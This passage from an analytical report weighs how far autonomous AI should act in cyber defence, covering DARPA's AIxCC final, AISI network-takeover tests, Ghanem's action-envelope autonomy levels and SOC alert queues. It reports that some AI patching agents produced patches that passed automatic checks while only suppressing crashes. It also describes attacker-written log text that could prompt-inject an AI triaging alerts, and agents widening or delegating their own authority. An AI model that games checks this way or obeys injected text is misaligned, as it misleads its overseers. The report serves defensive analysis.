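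| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% | Showed no activity after the fourth phase; largest accuracy penalty |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% | Bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | A configuration fault; missed flaws that simpler tools find |

Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. Another finalist, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. An engineer on call might have fixed some of these failures quickly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only standard techniques, but ran reliably, would have finished in the top three. A company that wants its defences to act alone should therefore consider how they behave when they fail with no engineer available, as well as how capable they are.

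Automatic checks can miss bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, then had two people review the results by hand. Among patches that had passed every automatic check, the reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by capping how many times a faulty loop could run. Another fixed the crash but introduced a memory leak. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models probably do better. But an autonomous system would use much the same checks to decide whether its patch was ready.

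The competition fits Chismon's point about success signals rather well. When a program crashes, the crash confirms that a flaw finder has succeeded. A patch writer gets a weaker signal, because the crash stops whether the repair is good or bad. Software that isolates machines on a live network gets a weaker signal still, and its mistakes hurt real users, whereas a bad patch in the final lost a team some points. So the result is strong evidence for letting machines search for flaws on their own, weaker evidence for letting them install repairs, and hardly any evidence about containment.

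The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a later pilot that kept people involved. In weekly sessions over a month, staff from nine government organisations used models to scan their public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. That cost excludes staff time, and the count includes weaknesses that departments already knew about or had other protection against. One serious flaw let a stranger run code on a government build system by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses. However, the agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them, and the real ones still had to be queued for patching.

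### The obstacles outside the software

That queue is one of the main objections to Cyber Shield. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Computer Weekly whether the findings of a large-scale scanner might "simply disappear into the abyss". Michael Adjej of Illumio, which sells network segmentation, pointed to legacy systems, slow patching and cost. An agent may write a repair in 45 minutes, but a hospital with a fifteen-year-old server may have no supported version to install and no spare machine to use during the work.

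Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, doubts that Cyber Shield is aimed at the right weaknesses. His testers commonly find weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and misconfigured systems, and most organisations now being breached aren't falling to sophisticated AI attacks. These critics all work for security companies and may want the money spent on what they sell. But the NCSC broadly agrees with them about the basics. In November it said in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed.

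The most telling objection came from the NCSC itself, eleven weeks after it published the Cyber Shield design. Chismon's post concludes, in a line quoted by Martin, that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's whole job is the attack, whereas a company has to fund its defence alongside everything else. Heaton repeats the post's examples of what delays defenders, such as getting the budget to replace an old server or persuading whoever runs a system to allow time for patching. An agent can therefore speed up nearly all of the attacker's work but only the technical part of the defender's.

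This is compatible with Cyber Shield, at least formally. The programme is a research effort that may take years, while the post is about what organisations can rely on now. Chismon tells them not to wait for agentic defence and to keep improving security "the traditional way", and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved parts. But if Chismon is right about the causes of delay, better agents won't remove them. Before a blue agent can patch a server at three in the morning, the owner has to agree to let it, accept the risk of an outage, and have a tested way to undo the patch, all of which takes people time to arrange.

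Chismon's forecast that attackers will gain more had not yet been confirmed when the post appeared. Martin noted in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

### Hutchins's case against the race

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks defenders are wrong to prepare for a race on speed. *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 post on Hutchins's site, MalwareTech, first notes that worms spread quickly without AI. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. A language model is a slow form of automation, and Hutchins estimates that one would take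 between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to triage a text as long as the post.

Moving from the first compromised machine to more valuable ones is the part of an attack that people still do by hand, mainly in espionage and ransomware. Hutchins thinks an ordinary script could do most of that too, and that criminals haven't bothered to automate it because they succeed often enough without doing so. Intruders were also already getting faster at this stage before ChatGPT existed.

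Hutchins's next argument is about where defenders lose time, and it is stronger. A defence stops the intruder only if

detection + triage + approval + remediation < the time the intruder needs

AI products for the SOC mostly shorten triage. Hutchins gives the example of an intruder who needs 29 minutes and a company that needs 30 to lock accounts and cut off machines. The company loses even if triage is instant. In many organisations, the SOC declares an incident promptly, but other departments then discuss what to do, sometimes for days. The ransomware often goes off during that discussion.

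This is a good argument against buying an AI analyst and leaving the rest of the process unchanged. It doesn't apply to software that carries out the containment itself, as Microsoft's did at QNET. Hutchins's arithmetic is a reason to automate that step, and Hutchins agrees that it should be automated, but not that this requires AI.

Prevention comes first in Hutchins's plan. On the accounts laptop, Credential Guard would move the password hashes out of LSASS into a separate virtual environment, so that an intruder who copies LSASS's memory gets nothing useful. Windows LAPS gives each machine a different local administrator password, so a hash stolen from this laptop doesn't work on the next. Network segmentation stops laptops from connecting to each other when they have no reason to, and IT staff never log on to employees' machines with accounts that control the whole network. These measures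 work equally well whether the intruder takes an hour or a second. They also suit human oversight unusually well, because an administrator can test the settings beforehand and nobody has to make a decision during the attack.

They still need management's approval. Hutchins admits that executives often see this kind of hardening as slow, expensive and disruptive, and buy a SOC service instead. A new segmentation rule can break a business function just as a blue agent's firewall change can. "Do the basics" has been the standard advice for years, but the companies that most need it have not followed it.

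When intruders get through anyway, Hutchins wants software to respond to certain alerts by immediately quarantining the machine and locking the account, without waiting for an analyst. The main example is copying credentials from memory, which software almost never does by accident. A company can reconnect a laptop later, but "you can't un-ransom a network". Nobody approves each action, so people are no more involved at the moment of isolation than they are under Cyber Shield. But Hutchins would have the software follow a fixed rule. Before switching on the rule, an administrator can go through last year's alerts and count the employees it would have locked out. This check is harder for an agent that may respond differently each time.

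Fixed rules can block normal work. Some legitimate programs touch LSASS, and Hutchins notes that companies hesitate to lock a stolen account because some person or service is still using it. He asks what one employee could do in a few minutes that would outweigh the risk. That argument works for a laptop but not for the account that runs the payment server. Rules also cover only behaviour that somebody anticipated, as Morley complains. Hutchins replies that even an attacker with a zero-day ends up on the defender's own machines and must then do things that defenders can detect. That is true of most intrusions, but Heartbleed let attackers read passwords out of a server's memory without getting onto the machine.

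### Premises that later tests have weakened

Part of the post's argument depends on AI attackers performing poorly. Hutchins cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in three of ten attempts. He calculates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. That premise is now out of date. In December 2026 the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had compromised a harder network in every completed run, one of them at a median cost of $168, although this network also had no active defenders. In the same month, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

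Hutchins's claim that attackers are barely using AI is harder to judge, because laboratory tests measure what a model can do, not who is using it. By November the NCSC had published advice on attacks built with "agentic offensive frameworks", which suggests at least some use. Hutchins attributes the slow adoption to criminals choosing the cheapest method that works. By that reasoning, they will switch if a model now costs less than a human operator.

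The remedies are more convincing than the forecast. The November advice is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and Martin reports that when AI companies' models reached real systems during tests over the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The delay between an alert and remediation does not depend on how good the attacker's model is, and neither does the value of keeping passwords out of reach. The weakest part of the plan is probably its treatment of zero-days as a distraction. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, some of them will be in the protective software itself. Prevention will then depend on rapid patching, and the winner of DARPA's final, working alone, got about one patch in six wrong.

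## The case for limits fixed in advance

Hutchins trusts a fixed rule and Morley trusts a system with a good record, but both want a person to decide before an attack what the software may do during it. Many supporters of human approval accept this too, at least for isolating an ordinary laptop. The middle position makes this advance decision the main form of human oversight. An authorized person writes down which actions the system may take, on which machines, how often and for how long. The system acts at once within those limits, and people check a sample of the results later.

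Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out this position in detail and calls the permitted set of actions an action envelope. An action qualifies if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the system may not take it at all. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. The best way to judge its procedure for setting limits is to try it on real decisions.

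### An older version of the idea

Security teams worked this way on a small scale before language models. They receive long lists of "indicators of compromise" (addresses, websites and files that somebody has linked to an attack) and rarely have time to check them all. In 2020 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory led a pilot with US state and local governments to automate the response. Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020) describes a goal of cutting the time from detection to action from days to a few minutes. The laboratory reported that some preapproved responses took one second.

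The pilot's method, which Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, describes, depends on how much an organisation would regret a block. A block is "low-regret" if it is very unlikely to disrupt work even when the intelligence behind it is wrong. In the earlier cost comparison, this means choosing actions for which H, the harm from a mistake, is so small that p, the chance of one, hardly matters. The software works through the list as follows:

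1. It discards indicators that local rules mark as false positives, and those that existing tools already block.
2. It compares the rest with an "allow list" of addresses, sites and files that the organisation uses. Any match goes to an analyst.
3. It searches the network's records to see whether anyone there has ever used the address or file. If nobody has, it blocks it.
4. It runs further checks on what is left, blocks what passes them, and sends the remainder to analysts.

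Frick reports that up to 99% of the indicators that weren't false positives could go through at the third step. Teams also found it more efficient to review the automatic blocks afterwards than to approve each one. This evidence comes from real use, but the laboratory that promotes the method collected it, and Frick gives no count of wrong blocks. Blocking an address that nobody uses is also probably one of the easiest cases.

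Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) observes that many organisations insist on approving their own automated responses while letting an antivirus vendor take the same actions without knowing why it takes them. Those organisations already depend on limits that the vendor fixed in advance.

### Levels and roles

Ghanem sorts actions into five levels of autonomy:

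| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action, having first formed their own view |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts within the envelope | Watch, veto or halt, and audit a sample afterwards |
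| L4, full autonomy | Acts | Learn of it afterwards or never |

People are in the loop at L2, on the loop at L3 and out of the loop at L4. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight arise because some people mean L2 and others mean L3. But L3 depends on somebody being able to veto an action while it is happening. At QNET, the isolation happened so quickly that the SOC could only undo it. For actions that fast, L3 differs from L4 mainly in its limits and audits.

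The levels apply to actions, so one product can be at L4 for one task and L1 for another. Mayoral-Vilches instead grades whole tools, on a scale from no automation to full autonomy. Grading actions seems more useful to a buyer, because a tool's authority need not match its intelligence. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a 2026 survey of AI in IT operations, gives the example of a simple controller that carries out one pre-approved repair but has no general ability to diagnose faults.

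Ghanem also divides human oversight into three roles. An operator performs or approves individual actions, as a Tier 1 analyst might. A supervisor adjusts the envelope within the organisation's policy, monitors the system, halts it if necessary and audits samples. The accountable owner decides which actions may reach L3 or L4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome at every level. Ghanem wants this owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, so the head of the SOC would not normally qualify. A large company can probably find someone suitable, but in a firm with one analyst the owner may be a director who has to rely mostly on what the analyst says.

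Even with a well-designed envelope, the owner keeps the power to stop everything. Ghanem argues that this power has to work from outside the AI system, because an attacker who has corrupted the model may also have corrupted every check that runs on it. An automatic watchdog can trigger the halt, but a person still has to choose its thresholds.

### Five criteria and a rule

Ghanem's rule uses five properties of an action to set its maximum level.

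- **Consequence** is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is the property that Ghanem considers the most important of the five.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time a competent person needs for review with the time available. Ghanem defines it as the available time divided by the review time, but then calls it high when little time is available, which is the wrong way round. Turning the fraction over fixes this: T = review time ÷ available time. If an analyst needs ten minutes and the intruder will reach the next machine in two, T is 5. Whenever T is above 1, approval would come too late.
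- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the model can check the action. A fixed test is best, while a second AI model counts only if its failures have been measured and are close to independent of the first model's.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can shape the information the system acts on, or whether the action changes the defence itself.

| Maximum level | Conditions |
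|---|---|
| L4 | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, verifiability is high and exposure is low |
| L3 | Reversibility or verifiability is high and there is no time for review; or the action meets all the L4 conditions except one |
| L2 | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for informed review |
| L1 | Verifiability is low, and consequence or exposure is high |
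| People only | Changing the envelope or the system's requirements, accepting risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, signing off an incident |

The rows overlap, and Ghanem doesn't say which one applies when they conflict. A quick, reversible block that is hard to verify and open to manipulation fits both L3 and L1. If the strictest row always applied, many of the fast actions that envelopes are meant for would need a person. If the most permissive row applied, an irreversible action could reach L3 on verifiability alone, although Ghanem defines the envelope by reversibility. It seems most workable to keep that definition, so that nothing irreversible gets L3, and to tighten the limits within the envelope in response to adversarial exposure.

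### Four actions put through the rule

Ghanem applies the rule to about a dozen actions. The four in this table show how it works in a SOC. The levels are Ghanem's, but the reasons are a reconstruction because Ghanem doesn't publish scores for the criteria.

| Action | Main reasons | Maximum level |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking alerts | Changes nothing on the network | L4 |
| Blocking an address, with automatic expiry | Urgent; undoes itself | L3 |
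| Isolating a production server, restoration tested | Urgent; serious but reversible | L3 |
| Isolating a production server, restoration untested | Serious and perhaps not reversible | L2 |
| Retraining the detector on new data | Changes the defence itself | People decide, then L2 |

L4 looks too generous for ranking alerts. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) points out that command lines, filenames and email subjects in security logs may contain text that an attacker wrote. An intruder could therefore name a file to persuade a language model that the alert is harmless. If analysts read only the top 200 alerts, ranking an alert below that in effect means ignoring it. The software can re-sort the list in a second, but that doesn't make up for a week in which nobody looked at the alert.

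That is a reason to choose L3 with an audit of the low-ranked alerts, but a random sample would be a weak check. If the software ranks 10,000 alerts too low for anyone to read and one is a real attack, an auditor who samples 100 has a 1% chance of seeing it. Planting known attacks and checking where the software ranks them would reveal more for the same effort.

Blocking an address suits an envelope much better. If an analyst needs ten minutes to investigate someone guessing passwords from an outside address, the guessing may be over before the analyst finishes. The envelope might allow the software to block any outside address that isn't on the allow list for up to an hour, with at most fifty blocks active at a time. Because blocks expire, a mistaken one ends even if nobody notices it. But a patient attacker can also wait an hour and try again, so the software should alert a person when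 it repeatedly blocks the same address.

For the payment server, the level depends on whether the organisation has an automatic way to restore the server and has tested it. Managers can therefore justify giving the software more autonomy by rehearsing recovery. Approval can't replace that work because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains, reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorises it. The acceptable delay also varies: a twenty-minute restoration may be fine at three in the morning but far too slow on the last shopping day before Christmas.

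*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a response agent built along these lines. When acting alone, it can take only reversible actions, and it must write a script for undoing each one. It also tries every containment measure in a simulated copy of the network, to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only DNS server, which other computers use to find addresses. These precautions are sensible, but a newly written undo script hasn't been shown to restore the system, and the simulation can catch a problem only if its map of the network includes the parts involved.

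Ghanem's table puts isolation at L2 if restoration hasn't been tested. But L2 also requires enough time for review. If ransomware is about to reach the payment server, there isn't enough time, and the envelope's definition then leaves the decision to a person who will probably arrive too late. Tiered approval fails in the same case. Ghanem's framework handles it only if somebody has done the recovery work beforehand.

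Ghanem's strictest rules are for retraining, because it can make an intrusion part of "normal", a danger Morley acknowledges. Ghanem wants the owner to approve the change only after an independent party has evaluated the new model on data held back from training, and after tests for deliberate poisoning. This is hard to reconcile with products that keep learning. It is also hard to apply to bought software, since a Defender customer's accountable owner can't approve each new version of Microsoft's detectors. The owner could demand test results from the vendor or recheck the envelope after every update.

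### An urgent action that nobody can undo

Suppose an intruder in a chemical company's office network starts sending commands to the controllers that run the plant. Disconnecting the plant's control network from the office network would stop the commands, but it might also leave engineers unable to see what the process is doing. A reaction that stops halfway can ruin the batch or damage equipment, and reconnecting the network, though easy, won't restore the batch.

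The consequence is high, reversibility is low and T is far above 1. If a fixed test can confirm that the commands are unauthorised, the rule as written allows L3, because high verifiability can replace high reversibility, but the definition of the envelope forbids L3. Without such a test, the action falls to L1, where a person has to decide but doesn't have time to. Ghanem acknowledges that the framework covers software and that physical systems, where people often can't reverse an action, need separate treatment.

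The verifiability route has some merit. Industrial plants have long used automatic shutdowns that trip without human approval when pressure passes a set limit, even though this may ruin a batch. Engineers accept this because a gauge measures the danger directly and the shutdown leads to a state they know is safe. Intrusion detection has no equivalent of the pressure gauge, and an abrupt disconnection may not leave the plant in a safe state.

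Guidance for industrial operators relies more on preparation. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the US cyber security agency CISA and its partners stress human decisions and failsafes when operators add AI to control systems. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* tells operators to establish an isolation plan. Alston & Bird's *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, a law firm's summary, adds that the plan should match the operator's business continuity arrangements, and that operators should confirm they can isolate their sites or services. If the plant can run safely on local controls after losing its outside connection, cutting that connection becomes reversible and can go into an envelope.

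The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory similarly says that cases where a response has both high benefit and high regret are generally better handled through prevention. Some plants will still be unable to run without the connection. Their owners have to decide in advance, while they have time to consult the engineers, whether to risk a false alarm that stops production or an intruder who reaches the controllers.

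### Small actions that add up

A different problem arises when a faulty detection update flags a harmless program that runs on 3,000 laptops. The envelope lets the software isolate any laptop for an hour. Each isolation is allowed because it is minor and easily reversed, but within minutes the company can't work. Ghanem's criteria apply to one action at a time. Ghanem mentions rate limits as a control on address blocking, but the rule doesn't require a limit on the total number of actions.

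An accuracy figure is a poor guide to how many mistakes can happen at once. If the software isolates 20 laptops a day and 1% of those isolations are mistakes, it makes about one mistake every five days. Ten on the same day would practically never happen if the mistakes were independent. They aren't, because the same detector judges the same program in the same way on every machine. One misjudged program can therefore get many laptops isolated on the same day and cause an outage, even if the average day is fine.

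The envelope therefore needs to limit the total number of actions as well as each action. For example, it could allow no more than 25 laptops to be isolated at once, and no more than two in any one department, without human approval. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends rate limits on agents and other mechanisms to contain unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't suggest numbers.

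Any such limit is a gamble. If ransomware really has reached 500 laptops, a limit of 25 leaves 475 connected while the software waits for a person. An attacker who knows the limit might use it up with decoys first. A company could set a higher limit for cases where several independent sensors agree, since a single bad update is less likely to trigger false alarms in all of them. The choice still depends on whether the company worries more about a faulty update or a mass outbreak, and on how quickly somebody will answer the phone.

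### An attacker who wants the defence to act

The Johns Hopkins laboratory's 2018 paper lists locking an account after repeated failed logins as a typical low-regret action. That is true if the failures come from a forgetful employee or a password thief. But anyone with a list of usernames can enter wrong passwords on purpose and make the defence lock out half the company, without ever getting in.

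Ghanem's criterion of adversarial exposure describes this danger well, but the main route to L3 doesn't include that criterion, so an urgent, reversible action qualifies however easily an attacker can provoke it. If a person had to approve every lockout, the attacker could flood the approval queue. It's better to put a milder action in the envelope. The software could slow down login attempts or require a second proof of identity, and it could exempt the accounts that staff would need to repair the damage.

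Frick's method protects against a related trick, in which an attacker gets a supplier's address onto a list of known threats. Because the organisation uses that address, the method sends it to an analyst instead of blocking it automatically. This works well for connections that employees make to outside sites, but less well for an online shop, where new customers connect from addresses the shop hasn't seen before. Another drawback is that an attacker who operates from an allow-listed service gets the slower, human response.

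Provocation is easy to overlook, as one company's published tiers show. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how the automation company Dayos set limits for an agent that handles its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on whether human review was feasible. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to regular audits. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

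Password resets are in the first group because Dayos considers them fully reversible. They are reversible as IT work, but if an intruder persuades the agent to reset somebody else's password, changing it back won't undo the intruder's having read that person's emails. None of the three questions covers whether the person making the request might be lying.

### Who sets the limits, and who moves them

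Ghanem leaves each accountable owner to define "high" and "low", and concedes that this makes organisations hard to compare. It also makes the rule easy to get around, because a manager who wants L3 for the payment server only has to record an hour's outage as low-consequence. The Five Eyes guidance has the same weakness.

The argument for leaving thresholds to policy is that an hour offline harms a hospital and a bookshop to different degrees. Writing the threshold down beforehand and making a named person responsible for it also gives an auditor something to challenge. The argument is stronger if the owner states the threshold in measurable units, because "no more than 15 minutes offline and no more than 200 customers affected" is much harder to reinterpret after an incident than "low". For a few actions, an outside body can set a minimum, as the Five Eyes agencies do by requiring human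 review before an agent deletes logs.

The other main objection is that envelopes tend to widen. Every approval request takes somebody's time, but the risk it guards against is invisible until something goes wrong, so a quiet year looks like evidence that the limits are too tight. Ghanem adds to the pressure by arguing that organisations should handle growing volumes with wider envelopes rather than more cursory approvals. Dayos already plans to reassess whether its agent could handle some of the requests it doesn't touch today.

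Widening an agent's authority is reasonable when the evidence supports it, but it matters who decides. Ghanem leaves every such decision to people and requires a record of who made it. The Five Eyes agencies want controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier work by itself, and from passing its authority to other agents without an expiry time and a record. Some designs do provide for delegation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 proposal for controlling agents' authority, includes a level at which an agent may delegate bounded authority to subordinates. Zeltser's expiry dates would also help.

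An envelope can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. Suppose it allows the software to isolate "ordinary servers", and the IT department later moves payroll onto one of them. The software can now isolate the payroll server, even though the owner approved the envelope before payroll was there. Expiry dates catch this eventually, but linking the envelope to the organisation's inventory of machines would catch it sooner, if somebody keeps the inventory accurate.

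Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample of those taken within well-defined limits will catch more of the system's mistakes than approving every action, because approvers stop paying attention. This is a hypothesis for others to test, and Frick's pilots come closest to doing so, but they measured analysts' efficiency rather than the share of mistakes the analysts caught. Auditors also find mistakes only after the system has acted, when approvers could have prevented the harm. So even if the prediction is right, the higher catch rate is worth having only for actions that the organisation can still undo when the auditor reports.

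## Whether people can keep pace

Writing an envelope is worth the trouble only if people can't make the same decisions as they come up. They can fall behind because an intruder moves on before anyone decides, or because decisions pile up even though each one is quick enough. These problems need different remedies. Letting software isolate a laptop without approval avoids the delay, but doesn't help a maintainer with 500 reports of software flaws to read. More analysts would shorten a queue, but none of them could investigate an alert in half a minute.

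### How fast intruders move

The usual measure of lateness is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine or account to another, or to higher privileges. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that sells EDR software, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and another intruder was copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies that breakout time fell by 40%, from about 48 minutes.

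People can sometimes keep up with the average breakout time of 29 minutes. An analyst who opens the alert within five minutes and investigates for ten has 14 minutes left to isolate the machine. However, as Hutchins notes on MalwareTech, the 29 minutes have to cover everything up to containment. Nobody can keep up with the fastest breakout, which took 27 seconds. Microsoft's software at QNET would also have been too slow, since it needed 128 seconds from the first alert. A defence against an intruder that fast has to be in place already, as a block at the sensor or a setting that keeps reusable passwords off the laptop.

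CrowdStrike's numbers come from intrusions that its own staff track. The company concludes from them that security teams must outpace the attacker, and it sells products for doing that. The numbers may still be right, but they are easy to misread. The average leaves out the defenders' quickest successes, because an intruder stopped on the first laptop never breaks out. It also doesn't show how much the times vary. Most intruders might take about half an hour, or many might take five minutes and a few several hours, and an approval step would work much better in the first case. Finally, CrowdStrike measures from the moment the intruder gets in, so if the first alert fires ten minutes later, the organisation has 19 minutes left to respond.

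Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has measured how quickly one criminal group breaks in and hands access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is different from the time an attacker takes to reach a second machine. Much of the drop reflects a change in how criminals work together, since the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Hand-offs between groups appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

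The hand-offs still matter to a SOC because they can very quickly turn what Mandiant calls "minor" alerts into major compromises. Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as high priority and clean up before an attacker starts working on the network by hand. Acting sooner is good advice for any single alert, but it worsens the volume problem for a team that already can't read all its alerts, because it moves a large class of them to the front of the queue.

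Meanwhile, some intruders are staying longer. Mandiant reports that median dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups often hide on routers and VPN devices, which typically can't run EDR software. One of their backdoors, BRICKSTORM, has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. In these cases people had months to act but received no alert, so speeding up or removing human approval would not have helped.

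Organisations can also respond late when they have the evidence. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise in which a red team broke into a US critical infrastructure organisation. The organisation found signs of the team's first activity but failed to act promptly, and the team then took over its Windows domain, the system that controls accounts and machines. CISA partly blames weak technical controls and staff who needed more training and support. Automatic containment might have helped, though the organisation already relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection on the network.

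### AI attackers on test networks

These figures mostly describe human criminals using ordinary tools. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. The best evidence on what AI attackers could do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has models attack simulated company networks.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover, in April 2026, of a network called The Last Ones. Going from first look to full control takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, the result Hutchins cites, and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended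 system.

A later version of the same model did better, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial network. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend, while analysts still read alerts no faster than they did a year ago.

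For the next test, AISI spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The network separates the corporate, management and research systems, reserves a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and runs endpoint protection. Its builders did not deliberately add a way in. The model starts with network access but no domain password, and succeeds if it recovers the password hash of the research domain's administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models recovered the hash in every completed run.

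| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

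Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models studied network protocols, tested hypotheses about them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks. This is strong evidence that a model can take over a carefully configured network without human help when nobody is there to stop it.

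The AISI test is much weaker evidence about a network with a SOC. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that automated endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI responded to incidents. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI intended. Credential Guard, one of the settings that Hutchins most wants companies to switch on, was off because it didn't work well with the simulation. Other conditions probably made the task harder than a real attack, since Zero Energy had no employees to trick and no old systems that staff avoid changing.

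AISI's times offer some reassurance that people would not respond too late, but they aren't directly comparable with CrowdStrike's average breakout time. A SOC would have had 15 hours to notice the median run, about thirty times the breakout average. However, AISI timed the models to their final goal, while breakout time covers only the first jump between machines, which may have come far sooner. A SOC might also have caught the models early, or the models might have learned to avoid it. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which should help settle this.

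The models also ran with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what a customer could do with OpenAI's public service, where the safeguards offer some protection for now. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI puts the models that anyone can download four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, and the downloadable models' safeguards are easy to bypass. If that gap holds, criminals could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027.

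Cost may matter more than speed. A criminal crew can work on only a limited number of networks at once, but at $168 a run, a hundred attempts cost $16,800. Even if each attack is slow enough for a person to catch, defenders would have many more to review.

### When alerts outnumber reviewers

Suppose a security operations center has ten analysts who each review six alerts an hour, and 90 alerts arrive every hour. The team clears 60 of them, so the queue grows by 30 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 240 alerts are waiting even though no analyst has been slow, and a new alert will wait four hours before anyone opens it.

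The team's decisions start coming too late well before the shift ends. After 38 minutes, 19 alerts are waiting. The next alert waits 19 minutes and takes ten to review, and by then the average intruder has broken out. If the team reviews alerts in order, it will also be too late to stop the average intruder on every alert after that.

Analysts usually start with the alerts that software ranks highest, rather than working through them in order of arrival. This makes high-scoring alerts less likely to be missed, but low-scoring ones more likely.

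A team also needs spare capacity because alerts come in bursts. Under standard assumptions (random arrivals and widely varying review times), if ten analysts receive 54 alerts an hour, each alert waits about seven minutes on average. At 59 an hour, still within the analysts' capacity, the long-run average wait is nearly an hour. Idle time in a SOC lets the team cope on an afternoon when an attack sets off 200 alerts, even though it looks like overstaffing to a finance department.

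Managers can increase the team's capacity or reduce the number of alerts. Fifteen analysts could handle 90 alerts an hour with no slack. An AI assistant that cut each review from ten minutes to five would raise the original team's capacity to 120, provided that the analysts still check its output. Reducing the number of alerts is probably cheaper than adding analysts or an assistant, since companies that switch on every alert their products offer create much of their own backlog.

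### The 2026 backlog of flaws

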